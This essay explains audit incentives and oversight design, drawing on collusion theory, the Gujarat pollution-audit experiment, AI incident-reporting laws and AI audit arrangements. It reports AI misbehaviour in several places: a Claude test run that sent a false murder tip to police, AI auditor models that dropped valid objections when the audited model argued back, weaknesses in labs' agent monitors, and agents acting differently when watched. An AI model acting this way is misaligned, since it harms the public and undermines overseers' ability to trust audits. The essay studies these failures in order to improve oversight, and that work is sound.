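This case shows the incentive that worried Arlen, even though the main penalty was bad publicity. If Anthropic had never searched its records, the police would probably never have connected a spam message with an AI company. Because it searched and reported what it found, it drew a public rebuke and headlines such as The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). A company that ran the same test without monitoring it would have avoided both.

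Anthropic says it believes in being open about what its models do, and it may value a reputation for candour enough to accept some bad publicity. OpenAI, a rival developer, also disclosed six reports of concerning model behaviour in September, according to Fortune. But voluntary reports cannot show how many incidents companies have missed or withheld. A regulator following Arlen and Kraakman would be lenient about the gap in Claude's instructions, because Anthropic found and disclosed the result, and would reserve heavier penalties for poor monitoring and late notice.

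### Incident-reporting laws for AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the EU's AI Act all require some AI developers to report incidents. The EU's act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for systems with high-risk uses.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Highest penalty | Position in December 2026 |
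|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
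| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer | Without undue delay | 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duty in force since August 2, 2025, and fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems | The system's provider | 15 days in most cases, 10 after a death, 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | Set by each member state | Depends on when the high-risk rules start, which the Commission proposed to delay |

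A voluntary EU code of practice sets more precise deadlines for general-purpose models, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The false police tip probably fell outside all these laws. California's law covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen models or by a loss of control over a model, and harm from catastrophic risks. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU's definition requires serious harm, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies can mostly decide for themselves whether to report near misses, which aviation regulators work hard to collect.

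California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it never starts for a developer that never searches its records. The law partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to publish a plan that covers how they identify critical incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. A developer that committed in its plan to search its records and didn't has therefore broken the law, even if it found nothing to report.

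The American fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. If outsiders had a one-in-ten chance of uncovering a concealed incident, hiding it would carry an expected fine of $100,000, and the publicity from reporting it could easily cost more. Such a law relies heavily on employees who are willing to talk, because they raise the chance of discovery.

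California's law forbids developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but it protects only those whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who reports a monthly update. The state's general labour law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be illegal.

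New York's AI law has no whistleblower section, but the state's labour law already protects current and former employees, and some contractors, who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors and job applicants, all of whom may report straight to the authorities. Organisations with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. If someone is treated worse at work after reporting, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. In November 2025, the European Commission also opened an anonymous channel for reports about AI.

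These laws mostly address retaliation after it has happened. An anonymous channel offers little protection if only three people knew about the incident, because an inquiry that follows a report will reveal that one of them made it. Those three would be safer if the authority also opened some inquiries without a report, and announced in advance that it would.

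## Keeping auditors honest

When an office audits its reviewers, the auditors can skip work, overlook problems or write lenient reports, and the office cannot easily tell. In many industries, the audited company also chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to please the company.

Suppose a vendor that reviews denials for the claims office has to hire an auditor every year. The auditor makes a profit of 20,000 euros a year from the work, and the vendor would normally keep the same auditor for four more years. If a critical report has a 50% chance of ending the relationship, writing one costs the auditor 40,000 euros on average. If only 5% of false reports are discovered, the penalty for one would have to be at least 800,000 euros to remove the financial incentive to write it.

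Auditors can have reason to be lenient even when nobody bribes them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that a reputation for leniency attracts other clients. A client who already expects a good report also has no reason to pay for careful testing, so thorough auditors lose business to cheaper ones. Strobl and Xia found a similar pattern in credit ratings. They compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency charged the companies it rated and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

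### The price of silence

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that came out in its final form in 1986, started the economic study of deals between supervisors and the people they supervise. The theory treats such a deal as a trade. An auditor has found evidence of a violation and can hide it, and the audited party would pay to keep it hidden. The auditor reports honestly only if

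$$R + qL \ge B$$

where *R* is the auditor's reward for reporting the violation, *q* is the chance that the principal discovers a cover-up, *L* is what the auditor then loses, and *B* is the most that the audited party would give for silence. Economists call this the collusion constraint. *B* can be cash, but it can also be next year's contract or a job offer.

In the claims office, a flag costs a reviewer 200 euros, so the reviewer would pay an auditor up to that much to drop it. The office could prevent such bribes by paying auditors 200 euros per flag, perhaps out of the penalties. If every reviewer did every check, the month's eight or so false flags would cost about 1,700 euros in rewards. But auditors would then profit from inventing flags, or from threatening to flag careful reviewers who refused to pay them. Such rewards are safe only when auditors can hide evidence but cannot fake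 it, or when someone else confirms each flag.

Rechecking files that the auditors have cleared avoids this problem. If the office rechecks 20% of them and always notices a dropped flag, an auditor who would lose 1,000 euros if caught has no reason to accept 200 euros to drop one.

Under this constraint, Becker's policy of rare audits and heavy penalties also has a drawback. If the office doubled the penalty to 400 euros, a reviewer would pay twice as much for the auditor's silence, so the auditor would need to have twice as much to lose. The auditor needs less to lose when a deal is harder to strike. For instance, an auditor who doesn't know whose file is on the screen can't easily sell that person a clean report.

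### Bonuses that the audited party cannot see

Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, show that the principal can often spend much less than it would take to satisfy the collusion constraint. The principal mainly wants to prevent the violation, so it need not make every auditor refuse every bribe. Bribes only have to cost the violator as much as the violation is worth.

Suppose the vendor can save 10,000 euros by neglecting its work and would lose 20,000 if the auditor reported it. The office has a 20% chance of discovering a cover-up, in which case the auditor loses a bonus. The auditor will therefore accept any bribe worth more than a fifth of the bonus. A bonus of 100,000 euros would rule out every bribe the vendor would be willing to pay. But a bonus of 50,000 euros is enough to prevent the neglect, because the vendor would have to pay the auditor all 10,000 euros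 it saved.

The office can halve this cost by giving the 50,000-euro bonus to a random half of the auditors without telling the vendor which ones. Neither a small bribe nor a large one then makes neglect profitable for the vendor. If it offers a small bribe, there is a 50% chance that the auditor will refuse and report it, for an average loss of 10,000 euros. If it offers just over 10,000 euros, every auditor will accept, but the bribe uses up what the vendor saves through neglect.

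| Bonus | Average cost per auditor (euros) |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets enough to refuse any bribe | 100,000 |
| Everyone gets enough to make neglect unprofitable | 50,000 |
| Half get 50,000 and half get nothing, in secret | 25,000 |
| Half get nothing and the rest get varying amounts up to 50,000, in secret | 15,300 |

The scheme in the last row is the cheapest in the model. Ortner and Chassang compare the simpler lottery to Operation Ampscam in New York City, in which police officers posed as inspectors of electrical work and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who could not tell the officers from ordinary inspectors had to risk arrest or offer a bribe larger than the poor work was worth.

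The savings disappear if auditors can prove what they earn. An auditor without a bonus would show the vendor a payslip, because the vendor could then safely offer a small bribe. The lottery can also backfire if auditors already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes. Ortner and Chassang find that secret differences in pay help when strong reluctance is rarer than weak reluctance, but that the same bonus for everyone works better when strong reluctance is more common. An office that knows little about its auditors should therefore try a lottery on a small scale first.

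### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that has required yearly environmental audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. The rules already contained safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could also ban an auditor for filing a false report.

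The plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 plants for the new rules, and the other 240 kept the old ones. The experiment lasted two years and changed four things at once:

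- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a plant had to use the auditor it got.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Independent engineers measured 20% of the auditors' readings again. Auditors knew this rate but not which readings the engineers would choose.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

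The engineers came from colleges that never audited these plants. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually about ten days after the auditor. These back-checks served the same purpose as the planted errors described earlier, because pollution varies and an auditor could not know the correct reading without taking it. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

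| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors favoured this range because it made a plant look legal without making it look suspiciously clean. They even reported figures in this range for some very clean plants, perhaps because making up a passing figure was cheaper than measuring the real one. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the first two rows show that some auditors were still making up figures.

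Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. This makes it unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest firms. It also counts against some psychologists' idea that auditors close to their clients cannot be impartial whatever their incentives.

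Pollution at plants under the new rules fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because they released less into the water. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The average effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to believe those readings were genuine.

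The researchers tested the four changes only as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone would let auditors take the money and still sell clean reports. With back-checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable, and random assignment alone would not help if the fee was too low to cover the measurements. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay, because reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when this pay was introduced. But every plant under the new rules got the change at once, so something else might have caused the rise.

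In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. If the regulator still let plants pay their auditors directly, we cannot tell from the experiment how well the new system should work.

The claims office could copy the back-checks by having a second auditor examine a fifth of its 417 audited files, for about 5,000 euros a month. It would have to interpret the results more cautiously than the engineers in Gujarat did, because its audits miss half of all skipped checks. If their misses are independent, two careful auditors who look at the same skipped check will disagree half the time. One disagreement therefore means little, but an auditor who flags far fewer files than the second auditor over a year is probably not examining the files.

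### Why few violations can be bad news

Under Gujarat's old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers put the share at 59%. A regulator that saw only the auditors' reports might have concluded that most plants met the limit.

Even an accurate count of detected violations can mislead. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) gives the example of a division head who tells headquarters that few employees have broken the rules. This could be because strict monitoring deterred almost everyone or because lax monitoring caught only a few of many offenders, and headquarters cannot tell which from the number alone.

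The claims office can face this problem even if it knows how many files its auditors examined. Suppose they examine 400 files a month, and the effort a reviewer saves by skipping a check is worth between 0 and 8 euros, with every value equally likely. Reviewers know how thorough the auditors are and skip a check whenever the effort saved is worth more than the expected penalty. For simplicity, this example ignores false flags.

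| | Careless auditors | Thorough auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of skipped checks they notice in the files they examine | 25% | 75% |
| Expected penalty for skipping a check | 2 euros | 6 euros |
| Checks that reviewers skip, out of 10,000 | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| Skipped checks among the 400 audited files | 300 | 100 |
| Flags | 75 | 75 |

If the office pays its auditors by the number of flags, they earn the same in both columns and will choose the one that takes less work. They would produce the most flags, 100, by noticing half of the skipped checks, and reviewers would then skip 5,000 checks a month. No payment based only on flags, however large, could make auditors who care about money and effort more thorough than that. Doubling the penalty would not help either, because the auditors would then get the most flags by noticing only a quarter of skipped checks, and reviewers would still skip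 half of their checks. Buechel and Muehlheusser show that in other cases a heavier penalty can even increase violations.

Rewards for flags can also make dedicated auditors worse. An auditor who wants reviewers to do their jobs may monitor so strictly that few reviewers misbehave, which leaves little to flag. Paying that auditor for each flag creates a reason to monitor less, so that more reviewers misbehave and can be caught. The office avoids these problems by measuring thoroughness directly, either with second audits or by giving auditors files in which it already knows the reviewer skipped the check.

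A rise in reported violations is just as hard to interpret. Ortner and Chassang cite research from India which found that when more women served in local government, reports of crimes against women rose while the actual number of crimes fell. They prove that comparing total reports before and after a policy change can't show whether violations went up or down. Comparing auditors who face different incentives at the same time is more useful. If those with larger bonuses report more violations, and the people they audit don't know who has which bonus, then a small shift towards the larger bonuses, within the same budget, should reduce violations.

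### Who picks, pays and checks the auditors of AI

Three current arrangements for auditing AI differ in important ways from the Gujarat experiment: a New York City law on hiring software, promises that six AI companies made to the White House, and the work of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
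| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The regulator, rarely |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, by lottery | A central pool | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer or software vendor | The employer or software vendor | Nobody routinely |
| White House accord | The AI company | The AI company | No outside body |
| METR's reviews | METR and the company, by agreement | Mainly donors | No outside body, but METR publishes its reviews |

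Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may use certain automated tools for hiring and promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer publishes a summary. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped to build or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The rules do not stop an employer from choosing a lenient auditor or replacing a strict one.

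Studies of the law suggest that many employers avoided the audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs qualify, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no report uses no tool, uses an exempt one or is breaking the law. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), based on interviews with 16 people involved in these audits, found that auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors.

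The city's enforcement figures were misleading in the way that Buechel and Muehlheusser describe. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller, 2025) reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

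The White House accord applies to far more powerful systems. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it on September 29, 2026. Under the accord, each company should have internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord created no new legal duties, and President Trump said AI companies should police themselves.

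In December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to aim for the board committee to meet by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help a company design its safety controls and then certify them, or agree to leave the largest risks out of the audit. The criticism is sound, although Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements for auditors. Her proposals include disclosure of business relationships, minimum qualifications and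 independent reviews of audit quality. The independent reviews come closest to Gujarat's back-checks. The other proposals would leave the audited company free to choose its auditor, as Gujarat's certificates and time limits did.

It is better for auditors to report bad news to a board committee than to the managers responsible for it, but committee members also have an interest in the company's success. The six companies could instead pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors and recheck part of their work. This would be harder than in Gujarat, where more than 30 audit firms took standard measurements. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, so the same auditors would repeatedly audit the same companies, and it is less clear what an audit of such a model can reveal. Honest reports also reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator punished the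 worst polluters, but the accord has no such penalties.

METR's work comes closer to making auditors financially independent of the companies. METR has published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had not removed any information important to its conclusions. Such statements are rare in audits and make selective editing harder.

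METR's *Updates* records that the organisation raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR has said in the past that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to their models. It therefore depends on the companies for access but not for audit fees. A company that dislikes a review can decline the next one, so an evaluator has the same kind of reason to be lenient as an auditor who hopes to keep a client.

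METR calls accurate and impartial assessments its highest priority, and it has published findings that companies might have preferred to keep quiet. Its staff found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Still, outsiders cannot know what a more independent evaluator would have found. Companies could reduce the problem by promising evaluators several years of access in advance, regardless of their findings, and by letting a second evaluator repeat part of the work.

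### When the auditor is an AI program

An experiment described in Strange Loop Canon's blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* suggests that an AI auditor can give way even though it has no fees to protect. In each of 150 cases, one AI model made a decision and another audited it. The cases concerned purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and the disclosure of AI models' weaknesses, and in all of them the evidence fell slightly short of what the rules required.

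The auditing model first gave a private verdict. In most versions of the experiment, the audited model then replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict. In about one case in eight, the auditor objected at first but then accepted the decision, although the reply contained no new evidence. In one example, a model had passed its overall test but performed worse for small-business customers. The auditor noticed the gap, and the audited model admitted it but argued that disclosure and later testing would be enough. The auditor then changed its verdict to compliant.

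When the audited model could not reply, the auditor wrongly accepted none of 25 cases. If the true rate were 12%, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing none, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. A reminder to stay independent and not to mistake a polished explanation for evidence reduced the rate from 12% to 4%, though this difference is also based on only a few cases. The wrong acceptances include verdicts of "compliant with caveats", some of which a human auditor might consider reasonable.

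An auditor may misread the evidence, and a ban on replies would prevent the audited party from correcting the mistake. The blog post suggests that an auditor should drop an objection only after receiving the missing evidence or explaining why it was unnecessary. An office that uses AI auditors could enforce this by saving the first verdict before the audited system replies and having a person read every case in which the verdict changes.

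## Auditing a system that its builder controls

An honest auditor can still miss what is wrong with decision software, because the builder understands it far better than any outsider and often knows in advance how the audit will work. One bad rule can do more damage than one careless reviewer, because the software applies the rule to every claim.

### What a short description leaves out

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models a principal who oversees software too complex to understand in full and must rely on a short description of it, such as how its scores change, on average, with a few facts about each case. The principal decides which facts the description must cover and what it must show, and the builder then picks any model that meets those requirements. In the paper's main result, the builder follows the principal's instructions on the facts in the description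 and follows its own preferences on everything else.

Suppose a vendor sells the claims office software that scores each claim by its percentage chance of being valid. The vendor earns a share of every payout the office avoids, but loses that share if the claimant wins an appeal. People without lawyers seldom appeal, so the vendor would like to score their claims 20 points too low. The four kinds of claim below are equally common. The office can ask for average scores grouped by only one fact, either whether the papers are complete or whether the claimant has a lawyer.

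| | Complete papers, lawyer | Complete papers, no lawyer | Incomplete papers, lawyer | Incomplete papers, no lawyer | Average squared gap from what the office wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the office wants | 80 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| No oversight | 80 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 200 |
| Simple model that uses only the papers | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Complex model, averages by papers | 90 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
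| Complex model, averages by lawyer | 80 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 0 |

If only a simple model is allowed, the office can set both scores itself. This removes the bias, but the model treats all incomplete claims alike, even though those from people with lawyers are more often valid.

If the office allows a complex model and asks for average scores by whether the claim's papers are complete, it will require an average of 80 for complete claims and 40 for incomplete ones. The vendor can comply by raising every score by 10 points, which leaves people without lawyers as far behind as before. If the office instead asks for average scores by whether the person has a lawyer, the vendor has to raise the scores of people without lawyers by 20 points and has no reason to distort anything else.

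### When banning complex models wastes value

Some critics of opaque software would allow only models that people can understand completely. Blattner and colleagues prove that the principal does better with a complex model and a description if and only if

$$\min_{\beta} E\left[(f_B - f_P - x_D'\beta)^2\right] \;<\; \min_{\gamma} E\left[(f_P - x_S'\gamma)^2\right]$$

Here $f_B$ and $f_P$ are the scores that the builder and the principal would each like to give, $x_D$ is the facts in the description, and $x_S$ is the facts in the simple model. *E* is an average over all cases, and β and γ are the weights that give the closest fit. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the description does not capture. The right side is the error of the best simple model.

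In the claims example, the right side is 50. If the description covers lawyers, the left side is 0, so a ban on complex models would waste value. If it covers papers, the left side is 100 and the ban is better. A ban therefore makes sense when the conflict of interest is large and hard to describe, or when a simple model does almost as well as a complex one.

A ban never helps in this model if the two sides disagree only about which cases matter most and there is enough training data on every kind of case the principal cares about. Suppose an honest vendor built its software for another insurer, where three-quarters of the people with incomplete papers have lawyers. A complex model would still score all four kinds of claim correctly. A simple model based on papers would give every incomplete claim a 45, although the right average for the claims office is 40.

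The theorem also assumes that both sides judge scores by their squared distance from the ideal and that the principal knows the data as well as the builder does. In practice the vendor usually knows the data better, so the office might require the wrong averages.

### Why the fullest summary is the wrong tool

Without oversight, papers account for about 62% of the variation in the vendor's scores and lawyers for about 35%. An auditor who wanted to know how the software generally behaves would therefore ask about papers. According to Blattner and colleagues, many tools for explaining AI models choose facts this way, to lose as little information as possible. But the vendor and the office already agree about papers, so the answer doesn't help.

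They prove that the best description covers the facts that best predict the disagreement between the two sides. A regulator that suspects a lender of discrimination, for example, should ask about the facts that best predict an applicant's group, even if they predict repayment poorly.

The researchers tried this on about 300,000 American credit card accounts opened in 2012, with 518 variables for each borrower. The accounts were real, but the researchers simulated both the lender and the regulator. When the lender could use any model, its approval rate was 4.5 percentage points higher for the majority than for racial and ethnic minorities. A five-variable description that summarised the model as fully as possible reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and a description aimed at group differences reduced it to almost zero. A simple five-variable model whose weights the regulator chose left a gap of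 1.0 point and predicted repayment less accurately.

The near-zero gap in approvals depends partly on the lender's cut-off, which in this test was an 85% predicted chance of repayment. The average predicted chance still differed by 4.0 points between the groups, compared with 3.5 under the regulator's simple model, so a lender with a different cut-off might have a larger gap.

In a second test, the regulator cared about how well the model predicted defaults in a bad economy. The targeted description again did better than the regulator's simple model, in both good and bad economies. However, the researchers had to invent the bad economy by assuming that everyone in a sample of recently rejected applicants would default in it, and that none would in a good economy.

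The office has to suspect a conflict of interest before it can ask about it. If the vendor also marked down claims from older people, averages by lawyer might not reveal this. The vendor's contract is a good place to start, because it shows which mistakes are profitable for the vendor.

### How a builder can pass a known test

Once the vendor knows the office will compare average approval rates for people with and without lawyers, it only has to get those averages right. Suppose people without lawyers make 1,000 claims, half for 200 euros and half for 5,000, and 55% of each kind are valid. The vendor could approve 80% of the small claims and 30% of the large ones, and the software would pass because the average would still be 55%. But the office would pay out 830,000 euros instead of 1.43 million, and at least 125 people with valid large claims would get nothing. The office could detect this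 by comparing payouts in euros as well as approval rates.

Fixed test cases have a similar weakness. If the office tests every version of the software on the same 400 claims, the vendor can fit the software to those claims, which is easier than improving it on claims in general. Even a vendor that never sees the test claims can benefit from repeated attempts. If it submits 20 versions that each get a different 5% of claims wrong, the best will probably show an error rate of about 3% on the test by luck alone. The office should therefore withhold the test claims, draw new ones for each test and limit the number of attempts.

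Old claims may also resemble the vendor's training data too closely. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) describes a stress test, modelled on those for banks, in which the regulator runs the software on a scenario the developer did not know about during training. The claims office could test the software on a scenario in which a flood brings in thousands of water damage claims in a week.

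Rules about inputs are easy to check, but they may often fail to constrain a complex model. Gillis and colleagues point out that combinations of permitted inputs can stand in for a forbidden one. If the office forbade the software to use whether a claimant had a lawyer, for example, the wording of the letters might still reveal it. The office therefore also has to compare the software's results for claimants with and without lawyers, which means keeping a record of who had a lawyer for the audit, even if the software may not use it.

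A vendor could also submit one version for testing and run another, or change the software after it passes. To detect this, the office can keep a copy of the tested version, run a random sample of live claims through it, and compare the decisions. If the live version decides 1% of claims differently, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such claim. This works for software that always gives the same answer to the same file, but not for AI agents that behave differently when watched.

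### Letting bad outcomes trigger an inspection

A test of real outcomes is harder to game, but outcomes depend partly on luck. Gillis and colleagues describe a lender that can use a risky rule, which gives credit to many people, or a conservative one. For the regulator, the risky rule is worth 5 in a good economy and −1 in a bad one, while the conservative rule is worth 2 in either. The lender always prefers the risky rule, which earns it 6 instead of 4 in a good economy and 2 instead of 1 in a bad one.

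A quarter of the time, the lender's training data show that a bad economy is certain. The rest of the time, there is a two-thirds chance of a good economy, and both the lender and the regulator prefer the risky rule. An inspection costs the regulator *c* and reveals whether the lender's choice was reasonable given its data.

| What the regulator does | Lender's average profit | Regulator's average benefit |
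|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 |
| Bans the risky rule | 2.5 | 2 |
| Imposes a heavy penalty after every bad outcome | 2.5 | 2 |
| Inspects every model before release | 3.75 | 2.75 − *c* |
| Inspects only after a bad outcome | 3.75 | 2.75 − *c*/4 |

The ban and the heavy penalty both make the lender conservative even when the risk is worth taking. An inspection can distinguish a bad choice from bad luck. If each inspection costs 1, inspecting every model leaves the regulator with 1.75, which is worse than doing nothing. Inspecting only after a bad outcome leaves the regulator with 2.5.

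A milder penalty for bad outcomes would work equally well in this example and require no inspections. Gillis and colleagues note that the penalty could fail if the economy sometimes turned out well despite a bad forecast, because the lender might then risk the penalty.

Waiting for a bad outcome means some of the harm has already happened. The regulator also has the same commitment problem as the claims office.

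### Making builders bet on their own systems

Some contracts give vendors with bad software a reason not to apply, but an ordinary test may encourage them to. Suppose a trial costs the vendor 20,000 euros, and software that passes earns it a contract worth 1 million euros. If worthless software has a 5% chance of passing by luck, its vendor can expect to earn 50,000 euros on average, which is more than the trial costs, so it will enter. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) makes the same point about companies that run clinical trials of drugs they know to be useless.

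A simple remedy is to make the pass mark depend on the money at stake, an approach that *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) credits to Tetenov. If worthless software had only a 2% chance of passing, its vendor could expect only 20,000 euros and would gain nothing by entering. But a stricter test also rejects more good software. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Chen, Hossain and Chen, 2025) studies how to balance the two kinds of error when the pass mark also affects who applies.

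Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, instead let the reward grow with the strength of the evidence. The principal announces an entry cost *C* and a menu of reward rules. The builder decides whether to pay, chooses a rule, and only then runs the test. A bad builder has no reason to enter if, for every rule *R* on the menu and every system that fails the principal's requirement,

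$$E[R(X)] \le C$$

where *X* is the test data. Bates and colleagues showed that this holds only if each reward, divided by *C*, is an e-value. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the system is bad. The principal doesn't need to know how good any particular system is. However, the result assumes that builders care about their average profit, so a bad builder who likes to gamble might still enter.

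Suppose the claims office wants software with an error rate below 5% and tests it on 200 withheld claims. The vendor stakes 20,000 euros. Its potential reward starts at that amount, grows by about 3.2% with each correct answer and shrinks by 60% with each mistake. The reward is capped at 1 million euros.

| Mistakes in 200 claims | Reward (euros) | Chance if the true error rate is 2% | Chance if it is 5% |
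|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1,000,000 | 24% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 585,000 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 227,000 | 20% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 88,000 | 16% | 3.6% |
| 6 | 34,000 | 10% | 6.1% |
| 7 or more | 13,000 or less | 11% | 88% |

A vendor with a 2% error rate can expect about 413,000 euros, while one with a 5% error rate can expect only 17,600 and loses money on average. Instead of cash, the reward could be a limit on how much the vendor may earn from handling the office's claims. A small vendor with good software might still stay out, because it has an 11% chance of losing at least a third of its stake.

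A vendor that expects to make even fewer mistakes could choose a bet that pays more for a near-perfect result. The office can safely allow this, because no bet on the menu is profitable on average for a bad vendor. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) design menus from which different kinds of builders choose different contracts. A builder's choice reveals what it privately knows, and each contract comes with a test suited to the builders who choose it.

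When testing goes on for months, a builder may want to stop as soon as it is ahead. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows that a contract still deters bad builders if their average reward is at most *C* no matter when they choose to stop. The bet above has this property, provided the office pays only at the end.

If the office pays along the way and can't take the money back, it has to offer less. A bad vendor's stake has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever growing tenfold, so promising 100,000 euros at that point costs the office at most 10,000 on average. Promising another 400,000 at fortyfold costs at most another 10,000 on average. Together, these average costs could equal the 20,000-euro stake, so the office can't safely promise more. Chugg and colleagues also cite a proposal for similar contracts to protect customers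 from AI providers that secretly downgrade their models.

Drug approval already works somewhat like this, since companies pay for trials before they know whether they can sell the drug. Chugg and colleagues note that regulators may also grant conditional approval on early results and broaden it as more data arrive. But the cost of a trial depends on what the research requires, and may be too low to deter a company with a useless drug that could earn billions if approved.

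### Which requirements such contracts can enforce

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* when a regulator that sees only a limited sample of a system's behaviour can keep out every provider that fails a requirement and attract every provider that meets it. They prove this is possible if and only if the failing systems form a closed, convex set. "Convex" means any random mixture of failing systems also fails. "Closed" means, roughly, that a system exactly on the borderline counts as failing.

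A checklist can violate this condition. Suppose half of all claims are for cars and half for water damage, and the office requires more than 90% accuracy on each. Model A gets 98% of car claims and 84% of water damage claims right, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A vendor that sends each claim to A or B at random with equal probability gets 91% of both kinds right and passes, without improving either model.

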